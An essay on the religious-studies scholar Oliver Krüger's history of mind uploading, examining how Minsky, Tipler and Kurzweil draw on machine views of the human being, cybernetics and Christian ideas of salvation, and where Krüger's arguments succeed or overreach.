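# Oliver Krüger on mind uploading and religious ideas of immortality

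## Who Oliver Krüger is and what he asks about mind uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. A machine would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, and a computer would run a simulation of that brain. Advocates say that if the simulation thinks, remembers and feels as the person did, the person has survived and can live for as long as somebody maintains the hardware. The artificial-intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the idea from the 1980s onwards.

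Oliver Krüger, professor for the study of religions at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, asks where the idea of mind uploading came from. He completed a doctorate on the subject at Bonn in 2002, then studied Wicca rituals at Heidelberg and American funerals at Princeton, and has taught at Fribourg since 2007. His dissertation came out as a book in 2004, *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality"), and won a prize from the German association for his discipline. In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, Krueger (2005; the journal's spelling of his name) disagreed with the media theorists who saw uploading as a return of Gnosis, the ancient teaching that a divine spark must escape an evil body and world.

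The second edition of Krüger's *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (2019) is close to a new work. In the preface, he recalls that nobody he talked to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil, and he wondered whether Kurzweil belonged in the study. Around 2008 he suspected that the whole movement was a short-lived product of the millennium, since several of its organisations were dissolving. Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, proved him wrong, and Krüger restructured and enlarged the historical half of the book to cover these developments.

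An English translation by Ali Jones and Paul Knight, *Virtual Immortality*, followed in 2021. That year Krüger also published *"The Singularity is near!"* (2021), a computing journal article on how the same group of authors treat artificial intelligence. His list of work, *Publikationen & Vorträge*, includes lectures on the subject through 2022 and 2023, among them a keynote in Paris on posthumanist utopias "beyond the secular/religious divide". *The future never dies* (Krüger, 2024) takes a similar approach, treating the singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes impossible to foresee, as both a scientific and a religious idea.

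### Why here, why now?

In his book, Krüger seeks a historical explanation for how people at the turn of the twenty-first century could come to argue for the end of their own species, or at least tolerate the prospect, while expecting to live on in a computer's memory. He also asks why this happened in the United States and Europe.

Part of Krüger's answer draws on the philosopher Günther Anders rather than on religion. Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for the sense of inferiority that people feel before their own flawless products. He was writing about industrial goods, but Krüger applies the idea to images. Film, television and digital simulation show human figures that do not age or die, and a living body looks inferior beside them. On this view, uploading is a proposal to become as durable as those images. The thesis is suggestive but hard to test, since few engineers write about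 how such images make them feel. Krüger claims only that the images can produce this shame, and he rejects the view that media determine what people think.

The rest of the answer, and most of the book, is about how people fit new machines into inherited ways of understanding the world. Krüger names three: the European and American belief in progress, elements of Christian salvation history (the view that God directs history towards redemption), and the cybernetic picture of living beings as information-processing systems.

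### Transhumanism and technological posthumanism

Many writers call everyone who hopes to surpass the present human being by technology a transhumanist. Krüger argues emphatically against this and separates two groups. Transhumanism, in his usage, is the movement to enhance and prolong human life by technology. Technological posthumanism is his name for the view that artificial intelligence will succeed humanity, while humans live on as simulations. (He also sets aside "critical" posthumanism, a school of cultural theory that goes back to Donna Haraway. It attacks the humanist picture of Man and takes little interest in machines of this kind.)

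Krüger's first reason for distinguishing posthumanism from transhumanism is that they have different origins. Transhumanism developed in California from the 1960s around the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, the psychologist and LSD advocate Timothy Leary, and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Max More's Extropians emerged from that milieu in the late 1980s, followed in 1998 by Nick Bostrom and David Pearce's World Transhumanist Association. The posthumanists began publishing their visions in the mid-1980s and based their arguments on cybernetics. Krüger says that Minsky, Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil did not refer to the transhumanist movement or its themes until the early 2000s.

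The two groups also want different things. Transhumanists focus on life-extending diets, smart drugs, prostheses, genetic improvement and cryonics, which posthumanist books hardly mention. Krüger links this to a disagreement about who drives progress. Transhumanists think humans do, however heavily upgraded, so their outlook remains centred on humans. Posthumanists expect robots and artificial intelligences to take over evolution, with the immortal human in a virtual habitat as a by-product of their advance. The word "posthuman" usually means a perfected human to transhumanists and a wholly synthetic mind to posthumanists.

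Krüger thinks the promise of immortality is indispensable, even though it is a by-product. He finds it unimaginable that human beings would invent a philosophy in favour of their own replacement unless it promised them immortality. Moravec's own words leave room to doubt this claim about motives. In the passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that Krüger quotes in the 2005 article, Moravec offers a different comfort, the pride of parents in machines that will call themselves our descendants. People do accept their own deaths on such terms. Still, Moravec also included uploading in his book, as the others did in theirs, and Krüger needs to explain that pattern.

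In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* Krüger concedes that "the edge is fuzzy" between posthumanism and transhumanism, and suggests that posthumanism supplies the aim and transhumanism the way to it. His biographical sketches blur the distinction further. Minsky advised the cryonics foundation Alcor and signed an open letter in support of cryonics. Tipler was for a time co-editor of the World Transhumanist Association's journal. Kurzweil has written self-help books as well as prophecies and is now the best-known representative of both camps, though he calls himself a "Singularitarian". Krüger himself groups the two together as "post- and transhumanism" when he sums up. The distinction works well for the books of the 1980s and 1990s but much less well for classifying living people. It is still worth keeping, because what he finds in the writings of four authors need not hold for a movement with members,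 conferences and political candidates.

### A history of ideas, without a verdict

Krüger offers a kind of basic research that brings out the motives and contexts of the ideas. He says that he does not intend a philosophical assessment of either current, or of any particular computer technology or biotechnology, though philosophers may build on his research. His approach involves reading the authors closely, and he complains that few commentators do this. In the 2005 article, he says that most European theorists who mentioned Moravec did not consider what Moravec had proposed.

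The history of the word "transhumanism" is an example of what the method can reveal. In 2000, transhumanists still credited Esfandiary with coining "transhuman" around 1970. In 2004 and 2005, the leading transhumanists James Hughes and Bostrom published a more prestigious history of the movement, which ran from Francis Bacon through the Enlightenment to the biologist Julian Huxley, whom they credited with coining "transhumanism". Krüger, drawing on research by Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak, instead traces the word to the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall. Lighthall used it in 1940 to describe a state of the apostle Paul, and cited *trasumanar*, a verb Dante had coined to describe his own ascent into Paradise. Huxley's first known use of the word was in 1951.

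From this Krüger concludes that the movement's historians emphasise critics of religion and leave out theologians, above all Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who saw evolution as a movement towards God. The charge is slightly too strong for Bostrom, who does mention Teilhard, though only to say that his ideas have not caught on among transhumanists. But the correction about Lighthall is still right, and it matters here because the word had a religious setting from the beginning.

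Krüger does not keep to his abstention, either. In the closing chapter he states that a computer can never, even in principle, emulate real processes exactly, and he ties this to quantum indeterminacy. Whether an upload would have to be that exact is a philosophical question of the sort he had put aside. Brains undergo a good deal of random disturbance every day, and nobody thinks the person dies as a result. On the last pages he goes further and recommends accepting imperfection, ageing and death. He writes that machines are the deficient beings, since each serves a fixed purpose, while humans have abundant possibilities. Readers may agree, but this is a judgment that the historical findings neither imply nor depend on.

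### What do these authors do with religion?

Krüger's method is clearest in the chapter on secular progress and religious hopes of salvation. He opens it by asking what the authors in these movements do with religion: which ideas they take up, how their culture shapes the choice, and whether old patterns of salvation history persist in the result. He declines to ask whether the movements are a religion. He takes a similar approach to media, citing two sociologists of the 1960s who wanted to know how people use the media rather than how the media affect them. His approach is also part of a wider shift in his discipline from defining religion to studying what it does.

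The reason he gives is that opinions vary widely. Tipler believes that physics proves the central claims of Christianity. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt look forward to new spiritual experiences in a virtual existence. Minsky, Moravec, More, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky regard religion as an obstacle, or even an enemy.

Besides individual authors, there are organised groups of believers. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which started in Utah in 2006, had 637 members in 2017 by its own count, though only 62 per cent of them identified as Mormons and 59 per cent as theists. A Christian association followed in Tennessee in 2014. In Florida, the Church of Perpetual Life meets once a month, honours the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke as a prophet and remembers its frozen dead at Christmas. Krüger notes that all these groups expect these blessings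 from technical progress and not from the direct intervention of a god.

Krüger's question brings out a selective use of religion that asking "religion or not?" would miss. Tipler and Rothblatt both draw on *The Buddha in the Robot*, a book by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, which Tipler cites as evidence that technical progress will overcome all religion. According to Krüger, though, Mori meant that a robot's "Buddha-nature" lay in what it could teach people about themselves, and that humans and robots alike would gain freedom by accepting their limits. Tipler and Rothblatt present Buddhism as compatible with technological immortality but leave out compassion, which Krüger considers the centre of its teaching on salvation. They keep the parts of a religion that promise the individual greater powers.

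In one footnote, Krüger responds to two scholars who had answered the question he drops. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, reads transhumanism as a new religious movement, a reading Krüger calls inconsistent. William Sims Bainbridge, a scholar of religion and himself a transhumanist, presents it as the force that overcomes religion. Krüger says both readings are convincing only if one ignores how varied the movement is.

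Bainbridge published "The Transhuman Heresy" in the same 2005 journal issue as Krüger's article on Gnosis. He and the sociologist Rodney Stark had earlier explained religion as a supplier of "compensators", promises of rewards that nobody can obtain in this world, above all eternal life. Their theory suggests that few people would still want the promise if a technology delivered the reward. Krüger's objection succeeds against Bainbridge's view as a description of the movement, because Mormon and Christian transhumanists exist and evidently do not think they are abolishing their faith. It does not refute the view as a forecast of what working immortality would do to the churches, because the present opinions of a few hundred people in Utah and Tennessee cannot settle that question.

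Tirosh-Samuelson's argument is harder to dismiss. In an essay on the supposed conflict between science and religion, she uses transhumanism and posthumanism to show how people give a seemingly secular technoscience religious meaning, even a promise of salvation. They expect technology to deliver transcendence within what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls the "immanent frame", the modern picture of a self-contained natural world. Someone can give technology this meaning and still despise every church, so the atheism of Minsky or Yudkowsky is not evidence against her. Disagreement within a movement doesn't by itself rule out its being religious either, since Buddhists and Christians disagree among themselves about a great deal, including whether there is a god.

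Krüger gives a better argument twelve pages after the footnote. He writes that posthumanism does not become a religious philosophy by reusing religious patterns, because its authors justify the course of progress by technology. That is a real reason to withhold the label "religion". But his view is still very close to the claim in Tirosh-Samuelson's essay, since he too describes posthumanism as a cosmic history of salvation. The two scholars disagree about whether to call posthumanism as a whole a religious movement, and about how much a scholar learns by doing so.

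## Marvin Minsky: the human being as a thinking machine

Krüger's history of mind uploading starts with the definition of the human being as a machine before turning to immortality. Krüger argues that a computer can simulate and replace people only if they are already machines. If they had a soul, or anything else beyond physics, a copy of the brain would leave out the part that mattered, and the promise of eternal life in a computer would fail. The definition also puts people and computers on one scale, on which people are slow and perishable machines. Following Günther Anders and the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, Krüger says that this definition makes human beings posthuman before anybody has built any of the technology.

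Advocates of uploading offer survival guaranteed by engineering, so they first need the view that the human being is a machine. A believer could object that God might give the copy the same soul, but no engineer could guarantee that.

### Minsky on mind and soul

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the definition most fully. In *Why People Think Computers Can’t*, Minsky (1982) described the common belief that a computer only imitates thinking on the surface. In *The Society of Mind*, which Krüger quotes from the 1988 edition, he described the mind as many small processes, or "agents", each too simple to think by itself. "Minds are simply what brains do", he wrote, and brains are machines with an enormous number of parts that obey the laws of physics.

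Minsky saw feelings as part of the human machinery because they help it reach decisions, and he thought humour helps people learn what is taboo. He was tempted to answer the question of whether a machine could ever be conscious by asking whether a person could. He argued that people know very little about how they work, while designers could give machines far better records of their own workings. This reply works if consciousness means access to one's own mental processes, but it doesn't address whether a machine with excellent records would feel anything.

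Minsky argued against the soul on the grounds that thinking depends on learning, and learning means change. A soul that is complete at birth cannot change, so it could contribute nothing to thought, and having one would be "a destiny the same as death". He saw the value of a self in what it builds up over a lifetime, "its vast constructed crust", rather than in some precious core. He also blamed religious leaders for the lack of progress against death, since they had taught people to believe in everlasting life instead of working on the technical problem.

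Krüger objects that Minsky takes up a religious idea without distinguishing its versions and then asks only how it would be useful to an information-processing system. The objection is fair. Elsewhere in the book, Krüger describes David Hartley, an eighteenth-century English physician and Anglican who believed that a soul makes gradual spiritual progress. Minsky's argument does not apply to such a soul, so to answer Hartley he would have to rely on his other claim, that brains already do everything a soul is supposed to do.

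### Does the mind own the body?

Krüger also infers from two of Minsky's remarks that Minsky assumes the body is the mind's possession and instrument. Minsky writes that people never touch the world directly, since signals reach the brain only through receptors and nerves, and that nobody can control or use a tool without possessing it. Ten pages later, Krüger presents his inference as Minsky's own description of the body, with a footnote that cites only the pages on perception.

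The inference is doubtful because, if minds are what brains do, a mind is an activity of the body, and an activity doesn't own the thing that performs it. Minsky also denies that there is a core self that could own the body.

Minsky's texts do support the view that he thought the body replaceable. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) complains that our health often fails before we attain wisdom and wealth, and predicts that we will eventually use nanotechnology to replace our brains entirely. He had already argued that a brain would work as before if chips replaced its cells. This is a version of the pattern theory of identity, which holds that a person survives wherever the right pattern of information continues. He adds in the 1994 article that, needless to say, "we'll be making ourselves into machines". Krüger notes that Minsky, who had said for years that people were machines,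 was now explaining how they could become machines.

Krüger calls the resulting view of the human being both materialist and dualist, because in it the body is all there is, yet only the body's mental functions count as the person. Functionalists would reject the label "dualist". They hold that a thought is defined by the role it plays, not by the material that plays it. One can distinguish the role from the material, as one distinguishes a tune from a piano, without believing in an immaterial soul.

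### From clockwork to telegrams

The idea is old, and Krüger shows how each thinker changed it. René Descartes explained only part of the human being as a machine. In a treatise on the human being written in 1633, he imagined a statue of earth that God had built to resemble us, with organs that work like the weights and wheels of a clock. It could walk, eat and breathe without a soul. Descartes even allowed it memory, moods and imagination, driven by very fine particles of the blood, but he reserved reasoning and willing for an immaterial soul. In 1637 he added that an artificial animal might pass for a real one, but an artificial human being could never hold a real conversation. Krüger sees this as a forerunner of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's.

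Hans Moravec claims Descartes as an ancestor and suggests that Descartes would have given up the soul if he had known about computers. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie did give it up. A severe fever persuaded him that body and mind depend closely on each other, and he went on to argue that the body itself thinks. In *L'Homme machine*, written in 1747, he calls "soul" an empty word for the part of us that thinks, which he places in the brain. He asked why abstract thought should heat his blood if that part were not there.

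This is close to Minsky's position, but Krüger knows of no posthumanist who cites La Mettrie. He suggests that the idea reached them through monism, a popular movement in the decades around 1900 that rejected any division between mind and matter. A book by its German leader, the biologist Ernst Haeckel, appeared in 24 languages. This route is plausible, but Krüger does not document it for Minsky. Materialism was common in laboratories, and Minsky could have picked it up there.

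The founders of cybernetics compared human beings to a different kind of machine. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, studied how messages control the behaviour of animals and devices. A nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a vacuum tube in an early computer was either on or off, so Wiener treated the study of the brain as a branch of communications engineering. In 1950 he extended this idea to the whole person. He compared the individuality of a living body to that of a flame rather than a stone, because the body keeps its form while its matter changes. Since a form can be transmitted, he saw no absolute boundary between sending a telegram and sending a human being, and he briefly discussed how one might scan a body and rebuild it.

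Wiener and a colleague wrote that "as objects of scientific inquiry, humans do not differ from machines". This is a rule of method, and Wiener did not conclude from it that people are nothing but machines. He said that anyone who values human beings merely as instruments of production agrees with the slave merchant. Krüger still thinks the comparison was a trap, because Wiener and his fellow cyberneticist John von Neumann set humans apart by their greater complexity, and that advantage shrinks as machines improve.

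In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer, introduced a measure of information that does not depend on meaning. He was studying how to reproduce at one end of a line a message selected at the other. The measure depends on how many messages the sender could have selected. If there are *N* equally likely messages, each carries log₂ *N* bits, so one message out of eight carries three bits, whatever it says. Shannon's co-author Warren Weaver compared the theory to a discreet post-office clerk who accepts every telegram and ignores the contents. Donald MacKay, a British researcher, wanted the measure to depend on the receiver's situation, but then the amount of information could change with every receiver, and Shannon's version became the standard.

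Shannon insisted that his theory applied to telecommunications and not to communication in general. Krüger's main criticism is that the posthumanists nevertheless used its concept of information for an ideology that, as he wrote in 2005, "ties personal human identity to a disembodied pattern of information".

This is largely persuasive as history. Shannon's measure can be used to count the bits in a brain scan, but that is no reason to think that running the scan would continue anybody's life. The charge oversimplifies who took the idea out of context, though. Wiener had already extended it from the telegraph to the person, and the posthumanists added permanent storage. Minsky's theory depends little on Shannon's, since it is about what the agents in a mind do for one another, not how many bits they exchange. The charge also conflicts with Krüger's method. He says he cannot use "misinterpretation"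 as a category because he wants to study what readers make of older ideas, not mark their mistakes. "Ideology" is not a neutral description, even if "out of context" can pass as one. And an idea that began in engineering may still be true of people, so showing that it isn't requires an argument about minds.

### McGinn's car

Krüger quotes a 1999 argument by the English philosopher Colin McGinn. McGinn grants that people compute, for instance when they do arithmetic, but says it doesn't follow that computing is the essence of mind. A human body and a car can both take you from A to B, but nobody concludes that the body is a car.

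This refutes any argument that two things are the same because they share one ability. A functionalist such as Minsky can answer that he never relied on one ability. He claims that all of mental life, including feelings and jokes, consists in what the parts of the brain do. A car matches the body in hardly anything except transport. If a machine matched a mind in every function, McGinn would have to say what it still lacked.

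The obvious candidate is experience. The two sides disagree about whether a simulated pain would be like a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet, or like a simulated addition, which is a real addition. Minsky's account of what feelings are for does not settle the question.

The Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Krüger also quotes, firmly believes that the brain is a machine but leaves open whether it is a computer. Minsky does not separate these two claims. Brooks recalls that people in past centuries described the brain as a hydrodynamic device, and that in his own lifetime they have likened it to a telephone exchange, a computer and the World Wide Web. If Brooks is right to separate the claims, La Mettrie could be right that human beings are machines and uploading could still fail.

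### Promethean shame and human abundance

To explain why anybody should welcome a replacement, Krüger returns to Promethean shame, the feeling of inferiority before perfect machines. Anders noticed it in 1942 at an exhibition of technology and developed it in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956). He describes a worker who misses a movement at the conveyor belt, watches the belt roll on, and looks at his own clumsy hands as if they were strange to him. Engineers improve machines every day while the body stays the same, so man becomes, in Krüger's translation, "the saboteur of his own achievements". Products even have a kind of immortality, since a factory can replace each one with another of the same model. Anders expected people to respond by re-engineering themselves. Krüger thinks this amounts to a theory of posthumanism, developed three decades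 before the posthumanists wrote.

Minsky is an awkward witness for it. Anders said that he meant a real feeling and no metaphor, and the feeling Minsky expresses is delight. He hoped his readers would consider "how wonderful it is to be machines with such marvelous powers". (The theologian William Paley had praised the body in much the same way in 1802, as the most complicated or flexible machine anybody had ever contrived.)

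The machine standard is clearer in what Minsky condemned. He thought that football and pop music wasted valuable brains, and he wrote that we must not let the work of evolution "end up in meaningless waste". Krüger sees the Calvinist ideal of restless labour here, with information processing replacing work. The evidence for this reading is thinner than he suggests. Minsky says that it would be fun to ask religious people whether watching football is a sin, but his own view is that it is "less a sin than a symptom" of infection by a parasitic idea. Still, Minsky judges how people spend their lives by how much thinking they get done.

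Krüger closes by arguing, against that standard, that single-purpose machines are the deficient beings, not humans. He does so because the advice to tolerate human imperfection still concedes that humans are defective. He draws on a line from the novelist Brian Selznick about machines having exactly the parts they need and none to spare. On this view, people look deficient only to someone who has reduced them to processing information.

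In a footnote, Krüger connects this contrast to artificial intelligence, writing in 2019 that nobody yet knows how to get from specialised programs to a universal problem-solver. That premise is now out of date, since a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. The argument about value still holds, because a machine with many uses gives us no better reason to rate a human life by its output than a machine with one use does.

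The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whom Krüger quotes, imagined a cyborg that needs no food, drink or air and can erase any memory at will. It outperforms a human being because neither hunger nor a bad conscience can trouble it. But Lem argued that love and friendship are also forms of dependence, and that people value them for their own sake. An advocate of uploading can reply that a simulation could preserve love and friendship, but must then stop treating efficiency as the measure of progress.

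## Frank Tipler and Ray Kurzweil: the soul as a program and history as salvation

Minsky thought the soul a useless idea. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, kept the soul and redefined it. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he describes the brain as an information-processing device and the soul as a program that runs on it. By his definition, a person is a program that can pass the Turing test. (In the 2019 edition of his book, Krüger appears to attribute one of these definitions to Turing, but the name is a misprint for Tipler.)

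Krüger points out that Tipler has turned a test for machines into a test for people. Someone who cannot hold a conversation because of a disability or illness would fail it, and Tipler concedes that such people exist. The definition is also hard to reconcile with his promise to bring back everyone who has ever lived, since many died before they learned to speak.

### Tipler and Thomas Aquinas

Tipler grew up as a Southern Baptist, became an atheist, and says the logic of his own branch of physics forced him to accept the central claims of Jewish and Christian theology. He sees an "astonishing similarity" between his concept of the soul as a program and that of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas followed Aristotle in calling the soul the form of the body, meaning whatever organises matter into a living human being. Tipler notes that a form and a program are both immaterial. He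 adds that Aquinas's soul needs a body to think and feel, as a program needs a computer to run, and that the word "information" comes from "form".

Tipler also addresses a puzzle that Aquinas discussed. If a cannibal eats other people, the same matter has belonged to several bodies, so it is unclear who should get it back at the resurrection. Tipler answers that nobody needs the old matter, because restoring each person's pattern is enough.

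Krüger corrects this reading in a footnote. For Aquinas, soul and body depend on each other, and only the unity of soul and matter is a person, so a detached program would not be one. Aquinas wrote in a commentary on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians that "my soul is not I".

Tipler has a partial reply, since he promises the dead simulated bodies as well as minds. But his comparison of a program with Aquinas's idea of form leaves out the soul's tie to a single individual. For Aquinas, the soul is the form of one particular human being and nobody could copy it, whereas a program can run on two machines at once.

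### Resurrection at the Omega Point

The resurrection Tipler describes depends on how the universe ends. He assumes that it will stop expanding and collapse under its own gravity into a final singularity, a state with no extension in space or time. The sun will have burned out long before, so life can survive only in computers. Intelligent machines descended from us must therefore spread through the universe and steer its collapse. As the end approaches, the amount of information they process grows without limit, so simulated people could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time.

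Tipler calls this final state the Omega Point, a term he takes from Teilhard de Chardin, and identifies it with God. Life would then be everywhere, control all matter and know everything that can be known.

A computer that powerful could simulate every human being that quantum physics allows, including everyone who has ever lived. Max More believes that a person can survive in a computer, but he denies that Tipler's method would bring anyone back, because he requires a causal link between the original and the simulation and the method supplies none. The simulation would include a dead person only because it included every possible person, just as a library of all possible books would include your diary.

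Tipler's argument that life will last until the end draws on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), which he wrote with the English cosmologist John Barrow. Cosmologists generally accept the weak anthropic principle, which states that the universe we observe must have properties that allow observers to exist. The strong version adds that the universe *must* produce life at some stage. Barrow and Tipler's "final" version adds that once intelligent information processing has appeared, it will never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner renamed this version the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

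In 1994 Tipler proposed a "Postulate of Eternal Life" as a working hypothesis, arguing that a beautiful postulate is more likely to be correct than an ugly one. Krüger calls Tipler's argument circular because Tipler claims to prove religious beliefs by physics but builds them into his premises. Krüger is right about the postulate, but Tipler did want his theory to be testable, and later evidence counts against it. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse his theory requires much less likely.

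Krüger also finds a personal motive in the book. Tipler dedicated it to his wife's grandparents, whom the Germans murdered in occupied Poland and who, he writes, died hoping for the universal resurrection. This helps explain why he looked for a physics of immortality, but it doesn't affect whether his theory is correct.

Tipler claims the natural theologians, who tried to learn about God from nature instead of scripture, as his predecessors. Krüger compares him with them and shows how much he changed their ideas. The Anglican clergyman William Derham, whose *Astro-Theology* appeared in 1714, believed that God also cared for the other planets. He called the Earth a mere point in the universe and saw this as a reason for humility. Tipler rules out intelligent life anywhere else, so in his theory the fate of the cosmos depends on humanity's descendants. The older writers mainly used the design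 of nature to prove that God exists, while Tipler uses it to predict the future.

### Kurzweil's universe wakes up

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence from Earth to spread through space at the speed of light or faster and turn "dumb" matter into matter that computes. The resulting civilisation will overcome gravity and engineer the universe it wants, which he calls "the goal of the Singularity". He also considers a well-organised black hole as the ultimate computer.

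The book includes a conversation with Bill Gates, which Krüger suspects Kurzweil may have made up. Kurzweil says that humanity needs a new religion, and Gates asks whether it has a God. "Not yet, but there will be", Kurzweil answers. Once intelligence saturates the matter and energy of the universe, the universe will "wake up", and that is as close to God as he can imagine. Some of the exchange is banter, such as the suggestion that the new religion needs a charismatic operating system rather than a charismatic leader, but elsewhere Kurzweil seriously predicts that the universe will wake up in the last of his six epochs of history.

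Krüger argues that Kurzweil has taken over the structure of Teilhard's and Tipler's cosmic history, in which matter gives rise to life, life to mind, and mind finally transforms the universe, but not their vocabulary. He adds that Kurzweil avoids the term "Omega Point", refers to neither Christianity nor Teilhard at this point, and does not mention Tipler. Krüger also notes that Kurzweil thought intelligent life elsewhere was likely in 1999, but by 2005 had come to believe that we are probably alone, as Tipler had long maintained.

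Kurzweil's scheme closely resembles Tipler's, but Krüger goes too far when he says that it also corresponds "exactly" to Teilhard's. Teilhard expected human minds on Earth to converge and unite with God, not machines to fill the galaxies. Kurzweil also writes in the 2005 book that evolution moves towards the God of the monotheistic religions while "never quite reaching this ideal", whereas Tipler's universe does reach it. On this point Kurzweil is closer to some eighteenth-century English writers, whom Krüger discusses elsewhere, who held that people could go on improving for ever without becoming perfect in this world.

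*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the six epochs. In the last, intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. But most of the book is about artificial intelligence, work, medicine and the dangers of the next few decades, and it has nothing like the 2005 book's long discussion of the destiny of the cosmos. The pattern Krüger identified still frames Kurzweil's story, but a reader could accept nearly all of his forecasts for this century without it.

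### Spiritual hopes and secular unease

Martine Rothblatt shares Kurzweil's hope of new spiritual experiences but is more comfortable with religious language than he is. She founded the Terasem movement, whose principles include "death is optional" and "God is technological". In 2008 she helped the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco set up the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which lasted until 2012. Prisco then announced a "Turing Church" devoted to technological immortality and to humans becoming gods.

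According to Krüger, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and More are uneasy about this mixture of technology and religion. More prefers a rational plan of life to a religious one, because reality could refute the religious one at any time. Bostrom examined Barrow and Tipler's final anthropic principle and treated its testable part as a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky separates three ideas that people call the singularity: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He complains that people mix them together. Krüger regards such sorting as an attempt by transhumanists to give the concept a scientific-looking definition, since it excludes Tipler.

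It may have that effect, but the distinction is still sound. An intelligence explosion could begin in one laboratory without implying anything about the end of the universe, and not everyone who expects one expects to be saved. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman artificial intelligence, if built with anything like present methods, would kill us all. Krüger places a history of salvation at the centre of post- and transhumanism, which describes Kurzweil's part of it much better than Yudkowsky's.

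### Providence or progress?

If Kurzweil's future resembles salvation history, it could be read as the Christian version without God. Scholars have long argued about whether the same is true of the modern idea of progress in general.

The German philosopher Karl Löwith traced the idea of progress to providence, the Christian belief that God foresees and provides for the course of history. As faith in a God above the world declined, he argued, people came to rely on progress to provide for the future. He considered the idea of progress Christian in origin but anti-Christian in tendency.

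Hans Blumenberg, a philosopher at Münster, objected that this account treats modern ideas as if they were stolen from theology. He also doubted that the Christian idea of salvation could have turned into the idea of progress, because Christians expect salvation to enter history from outside and believe nobody can earn it, while progress develops within history through people's own efforts.

The technological singularity is hard to classify by Blumenberg's test. Engineers are supposed to bring it about through ordinary work, which counts as progress. But once it arrives, humans no longer control events, and everyone except the engineers can only wait for the benefits.

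Krüger thinks both philosophers separate religious and secular views of history too sharply. He also complains that they concentrated on French thinkers, many of them enemies of the Church, and treated British ideas of progress as an offshoot. He argues that religious and worldly progress belonged together in Britain and America.

One of his examples is Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and dissenting minister. Priestley expected people to gain greater command of nature, make their lives easier and probably live longer. He believed this progress would lead to an end of the world that was "glorious and paradisical". He saw this as God's plan, which people had a duty to carry out with the abilities God had given them.

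Krüger's American evidence concerns the millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ foretold in the Book of Revelation. Many Protestants placed it in the future and believed that human effort could help bring it about. Puritans took as their motto a verse in the Book of Daniel about the growth of knowledge at the end of time, and treated the advance of science as a condition for the millennium. In 1893 the Congregationalist minister Josiah Strong, who expected the millennium to begin in the United States, wrote that "the truths of science are God's truths". Such believers saw scientific progress as part of salvation history, and Krüger concludes that religion in America promoted the belief in progress.

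This evidence weakens Blumenberg's contrast, because Priestley's God works through human effort and doesn't need to intervene from outside. It weakens Löwith's argument less. If Priestley saw progress as God's plan and Kurzweil sees it as nobody's plan, then God was removed from the idea at some point, which is roughly what Löwith claimed. Krüger does refute the simpler story that science and the hope of a better life on Earth displaced Christian providence.

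### The persistence of interpretive patterns

Krüger argues that cultural patterns for interpreting history, God, humanity and the cosmos have persisted in Christian thought and Western philosophy, some of them for two thousand years. Tipler, Kurzweil and others update these patterns and combine them in new ways, which Krüger thinks helps to explain their success. Because they leave Christ out of the story, it can appeal to both religious and secular audiences.

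Krüger still declines to call the result a religious philosophy, because Tipler and Kurzweil justify progress by technology. This reasoning fits Kurzweil, who says his view rests on understanding scientific trends, but it fits Tipler poorly. By Krüger's own account, Tipler infers an intelligent creator from the wonder of creation, and a divine goal of history from that creator.

Around 2000, Krüger classed Tipler's Omega Point theory as exotic, and transhumanists wanted to keep their distance from it. By 2019 he wrote that its basic elements stood at the centre of post- and transhumanism, although Tipler himself was still an outsider. He points to Kurzweil's cosmic singularity and to the Christian and Mormon transhumanists, who share many of Tipler's basic ideas. Tipler sits on the academic advisory council of the Christian group. But the Christian and Mormon groups are small, so the case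 that Tipler's ideas became central depends mostly on Kurzweil.

Reviewers disagreed about whether Krüger was right to withhold the label "religion". In *Oliver Krüger*, a review of the second edition, the Heidelberg scholar of religion Inken Prohl (2023) praises the book as a tour de force. But she objects that his discussion of secularization ends up asking "religion or not?" after all, a debate she finds tiring unless the terms are defined first. She defines religion as imagined worlds that posit something otherworldly and draw their authority from it. She counts superintelligence, a collective superhuman consciousness and the Omega Point as otherworldly, so she classes these visions as religious.

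Prohl finds the label useful because it lets her describe posthumanism as the theology behind the hype about artificial intelligence. She also suspects that its religious roots protect it from criticism. She admits that the link between these visions and the technology industry needs better evidence. Her definition also depends heavily on the word "otherworldly". Kurzweil's superintelligence would be made of ordinary matter and, at least at first, follow an engineer's design, so he could reply that it is not otherworldly.

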